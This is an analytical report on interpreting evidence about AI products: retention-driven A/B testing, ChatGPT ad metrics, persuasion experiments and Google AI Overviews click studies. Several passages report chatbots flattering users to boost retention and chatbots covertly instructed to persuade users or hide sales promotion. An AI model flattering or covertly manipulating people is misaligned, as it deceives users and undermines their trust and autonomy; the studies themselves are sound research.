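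### Whether A/B tests steer chatbots towards retention

Critics argue that A/B testing chatbots favors sycophancy, even if nobody at the company wants it. Companies keep the updates that improve their metrics. Retention, the share of users who come back, is a natural metric because it is easy to record and closely tied to revenue. An update can raise retention by making the chatbot more useful, which is difficult, or by making it flatter people, prolong conversations or avoid admitting ignorance. If a company repeats the test for every update, these behaviors can accumulate.

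The HH episode fits this argument. So does Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) replies that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI says that it cares more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that a shorter visit is often a sign of success. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives this some support. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, so the wish to return partly reflected the model's quality.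 The two economists also tested 102 other models and found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. But they examined only the models' first replies to questions about decisions, whereas the worst cases reported in the press involved long, emotional conversations.

A/B testing by itself also has only a weak effect on a model. Choosing the best of five candidates changes the model far less than training does, because training adjusts it repeatedly in response to scores. The danger grows when a company uses the same signal for both training and A/B testing, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when that signal was users' approval of responses.

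Return visits are some evidence that a product is useful, but they can also rise when the product gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people each bring a chatbot one problem a week. Version A solves 900 of the problems in the first conversation, and the other 100 people come back the next day to try again. Version B solves only 600, so 400 people come back. Version B therefore gets 1,400 visits a week, while version A gets 1,100. To tell whether people return because the product is useful, a company would have to measure whether their problems were solved, and then compare return rates among the people whose problems were solved.

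A company that judges its product by retention will count the heaviest users as its greatest successes, even if they are doing badly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because loneliness may have led them to use it more.

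### Effects that change over time

Version B's advantage might not last, since people may eventually give up on a chatbot that keeps failing them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, describes a similar reversal in advertising. It distinguishes the short-term effect a company observes during an experiment from the long-term effect after users have changed their behavior in response. Users who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which the paper calls ads blindness, while good ads make people more willing to click on later ones.

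*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about this research, explains why short tests favor showing too many ads. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but the additional ads are lower quality, and over time people look at and click on ads less and use the product less.

In an invented example, a search engine shows two ads per page, and people click on 3% of them, which gives 6 clicks per 100 pages. In a two-week test of three ads per page, the click rate drops to 2.5%, but the total rises to 7.5 clicks, a gain of 25%. Over the following months, with three ads still on each page, people learn to ignore them, and the click rate falls to 1.8%. The company now gets 5.4 clicks per 100 pages, 10% fewer than it started with.

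To find out how much of the decline comes from learning, the company can go back to showing everyone two ads per page. Suppose people who had been seeing two ads all along still click on 3% of them, and people who had been seeing three click on only 2.16%. Both groups now see the same thing, so the 28% difference must come from habits the second group formed earlier.

Hohnhold and O'Brien also built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term metrics. A proxy is much more credible when the company has checked that it predicts the outcome of interest. Google gave ad quality more weight in its ad auction and cut the number of ads on mobile search by 50%. The blog post says these changes make Google more money in the long run. Hohnhold and O'Brien more cautiously suggest that reducing ads could be "long-term neutral, or even positive" for business. But they measured clicks on ads,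 and people can keep clicking on ads while losing trust in the company that shows them.

The usual way to measure lasting effects is to keep a holdout group, users who don't get a feature for a long time after everyone else has it. The company can compare the two groups after six months or a year. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". If it publishes results from these measures, those results will deserve more weight than early reactions to a new model.

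### Credited sales and caused sales

Advertisers want to know how many sales an ad caused, but it is much easier to count sales that came after a click. Digiday reports that before OpenAI offered measurement tools, one agency's client used redirecting links to track purchases and similar actions from ChatGPT ads. The client found that the ads were about as efficient as Google ads on searches that don't name a brand. This result is useful for comparing the two platforms if both figures count sales in the same way, but the share of buyers who would have bought anyway may differ between them.

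Suppose a company randomly splits 200,000 people into two equal groups and lets only the first group see its ad (again with invented numbers). In the first group, 2,000 people buy the product, 600 of them after clicking the ad. In the second, 1,700 buy it. The ad gets credit for 600 sales, but it caused only about 300. If the campaign cost $30,000, the company paid $50 per credited sale but about $100 for each sale the ad caused.

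The credited figure can also be too low. If only 1,200 people in the second group had bought the product, the ad would have caused about 800 sales, including some by people who saw it, didn't click and bought later. Readers therefore need figures for a similar group that couldn't see the ad, because the error can go either way and a standard discount can't correct it.

### Ad dismissals and the Ipsos survey

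OpenAI's claims about how users feel about ads in ChatGPT also rest partly on a proxy, the rate at which users dismiss the ads. This rate halved between February and June 2026, which eMarketer took as a sign that the ads had become more relevant. But to dismiss an ad, a person has to notice it and care enough to close it. If people learn to ignore ads, as Hohnhold and O'Brien found on Google, dismissals will fall even if the ads are no better.

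Most ChatGPT ads probably get neither a click nor a dismissal, and the people who see them may be content, indifferent or annoyed. According to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*, some early advertisers reported that people clicked on about 0.91% of their ads. If dismissals are also rare, well over 900 of every 1,000 ads get neither response. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, based on an unweighted poll of 409 people, suggests that how much consumers accept ads depends partly on how easy the ads are to ignore.

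The dismissal rate also depends on which users are counted. If 100 users see ten ads each, and ten of those users dismiss half of their ads while the rest dismiss none, users dismiss 50 of 1,000 ads, or 5%. If five of those ten then switch to a paid plan without ads, the remaining users dismiss 25 of 950 ads, or 2.6%. The rate nearly halves even though nobody has changed their mind about ads. OpenAI could rule this out by following the same people from February to June.

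Relevance can also be checked directly. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the marketing-software company SE Ranking found no topical connection between the ad and the user's prompt in 14.35% of cases. Those ads may still have been relevant to the user, because OpenAI also chooses ads based on a person's past chats and ad interactions. The figure also doesn't show whether relevance has improved since February, which would require the same measurement at two dates.

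Survey results seem very different. In Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, from February 2026, 63% of US adults agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less. Search Engine Journal reports that 27% agreed strongly and 36% somewhat, while 24% disagreed. With a sample of 1,085, the majority is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the respondents were predicting their own reactions. EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026) dates the survey to January 27 and 28, and ChatGPT's first ads appeared on February 9. Only a little over half of the respondents had ever used AI search. Ipsos also described the plan as "putting paid placement in the ChatGPT responses", whereas OpenAI labels its ads and separates them from the answers. Respondents who imagined advertisers paying to change the answers had good reason to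 expect to trust those answers less, but they were judging a different product from the one OpenAI launched.

The 63% is also the share of people who agreed with the statement, not a measure of how much less they expected to trust the results. Someone who expected to trust them slightly less and someone who planned to stop using ChatGPT could both agree. The survey is good evidence that Americans disliked the idea of ads in AI search before they had seen them, and OpenAI can't answer that concern with a low dismissal rate. But Ipsos did not measure how trust changed after the ads appeared.

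The dismissal rate and the survey could both be accurate, since people can distrust ads without closing them. Neither compares people who see ads with similar people who don't. If OpenAI made that comparison, it could record both what people say about trust and whether they still act on ChatGPT's recommendations when an ad for a competing product appears below the answer.

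## What peer-reviewed persuasion studies show and where they fall short

Academic researchers have run many randomized experiments on how much chatbots change what people believe and do. Readers can usually check these experiments far more thoroughly than a company's internal tests. But in most of them, people talked with a chatbot because a researcher paid them to, so an effect that was large in the experiment may be small among people who use a product for their own purposes.

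### Effects on beliefs and votes

Much of this research builds on a 2024 paper in *Science*, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. The chatbot used facts and tailored its arguments to each person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a follow-up with 955 people, in which the researchers introduced the chatbot as either an AI tool or a human expert and found no significant difference in its effect.

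In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that reduction would move someone from the middle of the group to a point where about two-thirds of the others believe the theory more strongly.

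*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger study, of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model, and rated it again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with a control group. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides, because it could come from many people shifting a little or a few shifting a lot. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

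The models persuaded best when they filled their messages with factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point, which is a reason to doubt a company that credits a large persuasive effect to personalization alone. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

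Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran preregistered experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to one summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

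*Nature* also published the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. One referee describes the manuscript as covering the US election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, which suggests that the team added the studies in Canada and Poland during review. People outside a company can't follow the revisions to an internal test in this way.

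The three main papers aren't fully independent, because David Rand co-wrote all three and Hause Lin co-wrote the two from 2025. But Velez and colleagues, a separate team, also found a large effect from a single persuasive conversation, so the result is unlikely to depend on one group's methods.

### Effects on what people do

Company claims are often about people's actions, which opinion surveys measure only indirectly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to visit another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. Persuasive AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with neutral ones.

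The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The second experiment provides stronger evidence that the two outcomes differ. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points against 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. A company that has shown a change in opinions therefore hasn't shown a change in behavior, or vice versa.

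In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
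|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same as the third row, but with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

The third row shows a very large effect, and most people in that group didn't notice any bias. But the researchers also offered everyone $1 instead of the book, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar. Many of these choices can't have mattered much to participants, and a shopper spending $200 may be harder to steer. The study is also better evidence about a chatbot that promotes products in its answers than about ads shown separately from the answers, which is how OpenAI describes its own.

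Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. This null claim needs the same scrutiny as a company's. The third and fourth rows differ by 5.7 percentage points, and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about a 12.5-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Labels may therefore have reduced persuasion a fair amount, though clearly not enough to eliminate it.

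The null claim in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* is better supported. AI-written political messages moved people 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw an AI label moved about 1 point less than people who saw a label naming a human author, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. Any loss of persuasive power from the AI label was therefore probably under 3 points.

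### What readers can check in one published study

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models competed with people to persuade 6,923 participants. The AI shifted political opinions by about 13 points compared with a neutral conversation. Ordinary people recruited online shifted them by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

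The paper lets readers check several things that they would have to take on trust from a press release.

The researchers preregistered all four experiments and listed their departures from the plan in an appendix. Readers can see that opinion change and donations were the planned outcomes, rather than ones picked afterward for their strong results.

The appendix includes the exact instructions to the AI, the survey questions and the payments to the human persuaders. It also shows that the human persuaders couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but may have favored the AI by slowing them down. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The AI's advantage over experts therefore came largely from how much it could write in a short conversation.

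The researchers excluded anyone who dropped out before the conversation or failed an attention check. Between 3.5% and 5% of the remaining participants never gave a final answer. In two experiments, dropout was lower in the AI and control groups than in the groups with human persuaders, which could have biased the comparison. To check for this, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have lost the same share. Removing the highest scorers gives the worst case for that group, and removing the lowest scorers gives the best. The AI was still more persuasive in the worst case.

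Anyone can download the data and code and repeat the calculations. However, the researchers released only 24 conversations, because the rest often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can therefore use the published counts of factual claims but can't check most of those counts against the conversations.

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the political questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, the AI's advantage was gone after about four and a half months. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it makes the headline result look weaker, so there is little reason to suspect that they reported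 it to make their findings look stronger.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, funded the work, and five of the eight authors list it as an affiliation. The institute doesn't sell chatbots, but evidence that AI is dangerously persuasive makes its work seem more necessary. That is another reason the open data matter, since skeptics can reanalyze them to see if they get a different result.

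### What meta-analyses can and can't settle

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so one chance result should be less likely to mislead readers. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang also found no difference in effects on attitudes or behavior, though AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do.

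The AI's win over champion debaters is compatible with the average reported by Hölbling and colleagues, which combines settings where AI did better than people with settings where it did worse. They attribute about 82% of the variation between studies to differences in how and where researchers used the models. The average doesn't predict the result in any one setting, so a company can't cite it to show that its own chatbot is no more persuasive than a person.

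Meta-analyses are also affected by selective publication, since small studies that found little may never appear in journals. Egger's test checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, which can be a sign of this. Hölbling and colleagues found evidence of such a difference (p = 0.018). They also used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies would have to be missing to explain a lopsided set of results, and the estimate was zero. They concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, which is slightly generous because the two checks disagree. However, a study in which AI clearly loses to people is about as publishable as one in which it clearly wins, so the bias may partly cancel out.

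Preregistration helps here because it creates a public record of studies that are never published, but not every study has such a record. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

The published studies also go out of date quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting the data for their *Science* paper in May 2025, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT before the paper appeared. Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in how persuasive they are. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. Companies, by contrast, can test the model their customers are using now.

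### From a paid survey to ordinary use

In a persuasion experiment, people agree to discuss a topic that someone else chose, and the chatbot is instructed to change their minds. Participants in the *Science* study needed only two exchanges to get paid but averaged seven, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting, though they might never have started it on their own. Ordinary chatbots also aren't usually instructed to persuade. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in the UK researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the researchers concluded that the move to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation.

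Velez and colleagues measured how much of the effect persists in conditions closer to daily life. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

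Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, those would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller effect is also less certain. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the AI's direction, and the result would have been borderline significant in a two-sided test.

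The experiment's other figures help explain the tenfold gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the AI's case at least once by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

The actual effect was 0.034, which implies about 0.07 for each person who heard the case. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and a weaker effect on the people who heard the case reduced it by another factor of five. The hidden chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

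Even fewer people would probably have heard the AI's case without the researchers' help. They paid participants to hold ten conversations a week, and when only a third of the group had heard the case after five weeks, they added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The participants were also unusual, since only 4,423 of the nearly 5 million voters invited enrolled.

Velez and colleagues had also planned a second survey four weeks later, but they canceled it because the first effect was so small. Meta may also have stopped Project Mercury because of its results, but Velez and colleagues disclosed their decision, along with five other departures from their plan. Readers therefore know why there is no evidence on how long the open conversation's effect lasted.

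The experiment bears directly on claims like OpenAI's about trust and ads. People who talked to the hidden persuader were more likely to say the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group, and their trust ratings showed no detectable drop. A company that tracked only trust and use could have truthfully reported no significant impact on either.

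### When the effect could be larger in practice

A hidden persuader has few chances to influence people's politics because they rarely bring the subject up. Only about 0.7% of the conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform were about the 2026 midterm elections. On a shopping assistant, almost every conversation offers a chance to recommend something, so limited reach should weaken commercial persuasion much less. Salvi and colleagues' 61% probably overstates what a shop could achieve with customers spending their own money, but the basic income result isn't a good reason to expect a tenfold reduction there.

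A determined company could also do more than add hidden instructions. In their *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. A company could use a similar method to sell products, and it has far more conversations to learn from. But if the chatbot pushes too hard, users may notice and stop listening. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were harder to persuade when they thought a chatbot was politically biased.

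A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election, but Velez and colleagues' interval for the shift in their experiment runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish that hidden persuasion would win any votes. It also lasted only eight weeks, and nobody knows what years of conversation with a trusted chatbot would do.

### Industry ties among authors, editors and reviewers

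Academic research isn't always independent of the companies it studies. In a January 2026 preprint, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked with the companies' employees, or held a job at one of them. They counted a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

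By that measure, 49% of the papers had ties, but a reader could have learned of any tie from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Only 21% of authors had any ties, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration.

Of the 80 academic editors the team identified, 34% also had ties to one of the companies, and none of the papers they handled disclosed this. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named had ties too. Assuming anonymous reviewers have ties equally often, the team estimated that about 80% of the papers had a link to industry through an author, editor or reviewer.

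The 80% figure is the weakest of these, because reviewers who let a journal name them may differ from those who don't. The 49% figure uses a broad definition, under which one author's link to Google is enough to count a paper about Facebook. That definition fits the purpose of disclosure rules, but it covers very different degrees of dependence. On the other hand, when the team compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Outsiders can't check individual links, because the researchers haven't released their data to avoid identifying people.

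A tie also doesn't show that a paper is wrong, and the team didn't test whether tied papers reach conclusions that favor the companies. It did find that ties were more common than average in research on how users share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms work. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how this could happen without dishonesty. A company funds researchers who already prefer questions that suit it, and the money advances their careers and helps spread their view of the subject. The 2026 data fit that account, but they also fit one in which companies simply seek out prominent scientists.

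Bak-Coleman and colleagues had already argued in the essay that industry was manipulating research, so they weren't neutral either. They disclose their own industry links in the 2026 paper, including a paid talk at Amazon and Microsoft funding for a research center that two of them belong to.

Their percentages don't carry over to research on AI persuasion, where independence is easier to achieve in one important way. Anyone can pay for access to a commercial AI model and run an experiment with it, which isn't possible with Instagram's ranking system. Velez and colleagues used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Outside researchers can measure the effects of persuasive conversations this way, but they mostly have to rely on the companies to learn how often such conversations happen. To judge how often chatbots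 get a chance to influence voters, Velez and colleagues cited Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026.

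## Cases where company and outside evidence can be compared

Two academics ran an experiment, without Google's help, to measure the effect of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows on many search results pages, usually above the links. Publishers complain that people read the summaries and no longer visit the websites that supplied the information. Nobody outside Google can rerun its internal tests, but readers can compare its public claims about this with the independent experiment.

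### Google's claims about clicks

Google's head of search responded to the publishers in August 2025 with *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid wrote that total organic clicks (clicks on ordinary results rather than ads) had been "relatively stable year-over-year", that average click quality had risen, and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" (clicks where the user doesn't quickly go back) than a year earlier. Reid gave no figures for these claims, but dismissed outside reports of steep declines as inaccurate and often badly designed.

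By April 2026, Reid was putting more emphasis on which clicks are lost. On a Bloomberg podcast, Reid said that AI Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, picks up a fact and returns to the search results, but that people who want to read at length still click. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* points out that Reid again offered no data.

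Google could test both claims by withholding the summaries from a random group of users. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that Google must already have done so. Agarwal and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University had no access to such a test, so they built their own.

### The browser-extension experiment

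For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. For two weeks in early 2026, a browser extension on their desktop computers recorded their searches and clicks. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to see Google as usual and 374 to see it without AI Overviews, with the other results moved up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

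The extension recorded when Google would have shown a summary, even if it hid that summary from the user. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare only these searches between the two groups. Including searches without summaries would have diluted the measured effect. The table gives the results from their April draft.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
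| Share of those searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Organic clicks per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Organic clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When an overview appeared, it cut organic clicks by about 38%. A June revision put the fall at 39.8%, from 0.62 clicks to 0.37, according to PPC Land. The third row is a useful check because the extension changed nothing on those pages, and the difference there is small enough to be chance. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups and the pattern reversed. People clicked more after losing the summaries and less after getting them back. The swap supports the original result, but it is a weaker test because only about 60% of participants had kept the extension by then.

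Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, and those lower down made no detectable difference. This doesn't prove that moving overviews down would bring the clicks back, because Google decides where each one goes and may put them at the top for questions that a summary can answer.

The Indian School of Business paid for the project, and Agarwal and Sen report no conflicts of interest. They registered their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the day before recruitment began. It named clicks as a main outcome and called for about 1,500 participants, but the study ended up with roughly 30% fewer. The shortfall matters little for clicks, since they had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of 5 percentage points. The study is still a working paper and had not completed peer review by July, when Search Engine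 Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* covered the revision.

The sample is a more serious limitation than the missing peer review. People who do paid online studies on a desktop computer may search differently from people on phones, and everyone in the experiment lived in the United States. The evidence from the AI Mode group is also weak because many of its members removed the extension or installed a workaround to get ordinary results back, so the people who remained were no longer a random selection. Their 0.36 clicks per search suggest that AI Mode sends even less traffic to websites, but Agarwal and Sen rightly call that result exploratory.

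Google had already rejected an earlier outside study. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google's reply, quoted by 9to5Google, was that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One reasonable objection to Pew's comparison is that Google shows summaries for particular kinds of questions, which might attract fewer clicks anyway. The same objection applies to a simple comparison within Agarwal and Sen's data. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview produced 0.38 clicks, 40% fewer than the 0.63 produced by searches without one. That is almost the same answer as the randomized comparison gives. Pew's method was weaker, but this particular weakness probably didn't distort its result much, though it took the experiment to show that.

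### Why both accounts of total traffic could be true

A 38% fall and "relatively stable" clicks can both be accurate, because they come from different comparisons. Reid compared total clicks between two years, while Agarwal and Sen compared clicks with and without one feature at the same time. Total clicks also depend on how many searches people make and on everything else that changed during the year.

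Suppose people made 1,000 searches last year and clicked 0.60 times per search, which gives 600 clicks. This year they make 1,150 searches and click 0.52 times per search, the experiment's rate for people with overviews, which gives 598 clicks. Google could truthfully report that traffic was stable. But if they had clicked 0.64 times per search, the experiment's rate for people without overviews, websites would have received 736 clicks. (The search totals and last year's rate are invented.) Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 19%, but the total barely changed because people searched more.

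The comparison year is also a poor baseline because it already included some of the effect of AI Overviews, which had launched in the US more than a year before Reid's post, as Search Engine Roundtable noted. A stable total could at most suggest that expanding the feature caused no further net loss.

Google might reply that the summaries caused the growth in searches. Reid wrote that people with AI Overviews search more and ask new, longer questions. In the experiment, people who could see the summaries made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, about 5 more than people who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries don't meaningfully change how often people search. But the estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 searches and a 95% interval from about 12 fewer searches to 22 more. To replace the lost clicks,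 the summaries would have to prompt about 18 extra searches per person, which is inside that interval.

The experiment's click totals are more informative. Over the two weeks, people who saw overviews averaged about 16 organic clicks from searches that triggered one, while people whose overviews were hidden averaged 23.5. The difference is about 7.5 clicks, with an interval of 3.6 to 11.5. These totals include clicks from any additional searches that triggered an overview, so such searches did not make up for the loss. Any offsetting clicks would have to come from searches without an overview. The experiment found no sign of an increase there, but it could have missed one of several clicks per person. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the summaries have gradually led people to bring Google more of their questions.

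Other outside figures conflict with Reid's claim more directly. 9to5Google cites an estimate by the analytics company SimilarWeb that human search traffic worldwide fell by about 15% in the year to June 2025. Like Google's figure, that is a year-on-year total, but it also covers other search engines. The publisher analytics company Chartbeat found that Google search visits to publishers had dropped by roughly a third, but publishers are only part of the web. Reid had said that traffic was moving from some sites to others, especially to forums, videos and podcasts, so publishers could lose many visits while the total stayed about the same. Google could settle the disagreement with SimilarWeb by publishing monthly click totals.

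### Whether the lost clicks were worth having

The claim about bounce clicks is easier to test, because it concerns the clicks that the summaries remove. If those clicks are mostly quick returns to the results, hiding the summaries should bring them back and lower the average quality of visits. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen added three measures of quality: whether people went back to the results with the back button, whether they left within 10 seconds without doing anything else on the page, and how long they stayed. None differed significantly between the groups. Search Engine Journal reports that about 18% of visits ended within 10 seconds, and that about four in ten clicks in the same tab led back to the results, with or without summaries.

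The registered plan listed time on the clicked page as a main outcome and bounce rates as a secondary one. But the researchers had calculated their sample size only for clicks, so the finding of "no significant difference" in quality needs the same check as any other null claim.

The comparison between groups also understates any difference between the lost clicks and the rest. People without overviews made 0.62 clicks per search, of which about 0.37 would have happened anyway. The other 0.25, or 40%, are the clicks that the summaries remove. Suppose that 60% of those had been visits of under 10 seconds, compared with 18% of the clicks that survive. The rate among people without overviews would then have been

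0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 60% ≈ 35%.

The actual figure was about 18% in both groups. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a gap of 17 percentage points, so this result is strong evidence that the summaries don't mainly remove visits of this kind.

The experiment could have missed a milder version of the claim. The published averages imply roughly 5,000 clicks in one group and 8,000 in the other. If every click were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. But one person's clicks tend to resemble each other, so suppose the true standard error was twice that, or 1.4 points. The experiment would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4 points between the groups. Because lost clicks make up only 40% of one group's clicks, a 4-point gap between the groups means a 10-point gap between lost and surviving clicks. The lost clicks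 could therefore have ended within 10 seconds 25% of the time, rather than 18%, without the experiment showing it. Google would then be right that the lost clicks were somewhat worse, though three-quarters of them would still have lasted longer than 10 seconds.

Google may also define quality differently, although two of the experiment's three measures come close to Reid's definition of a quality click. Sen told Seufert that the two sides might be talking past each other, since the extension couldn't record whether people bought anything and Google could study particular groups of users with far larger samples. Reid's statement that average quality rose over a year could also be true for reasons unrelated to overviews, such as better ranking.

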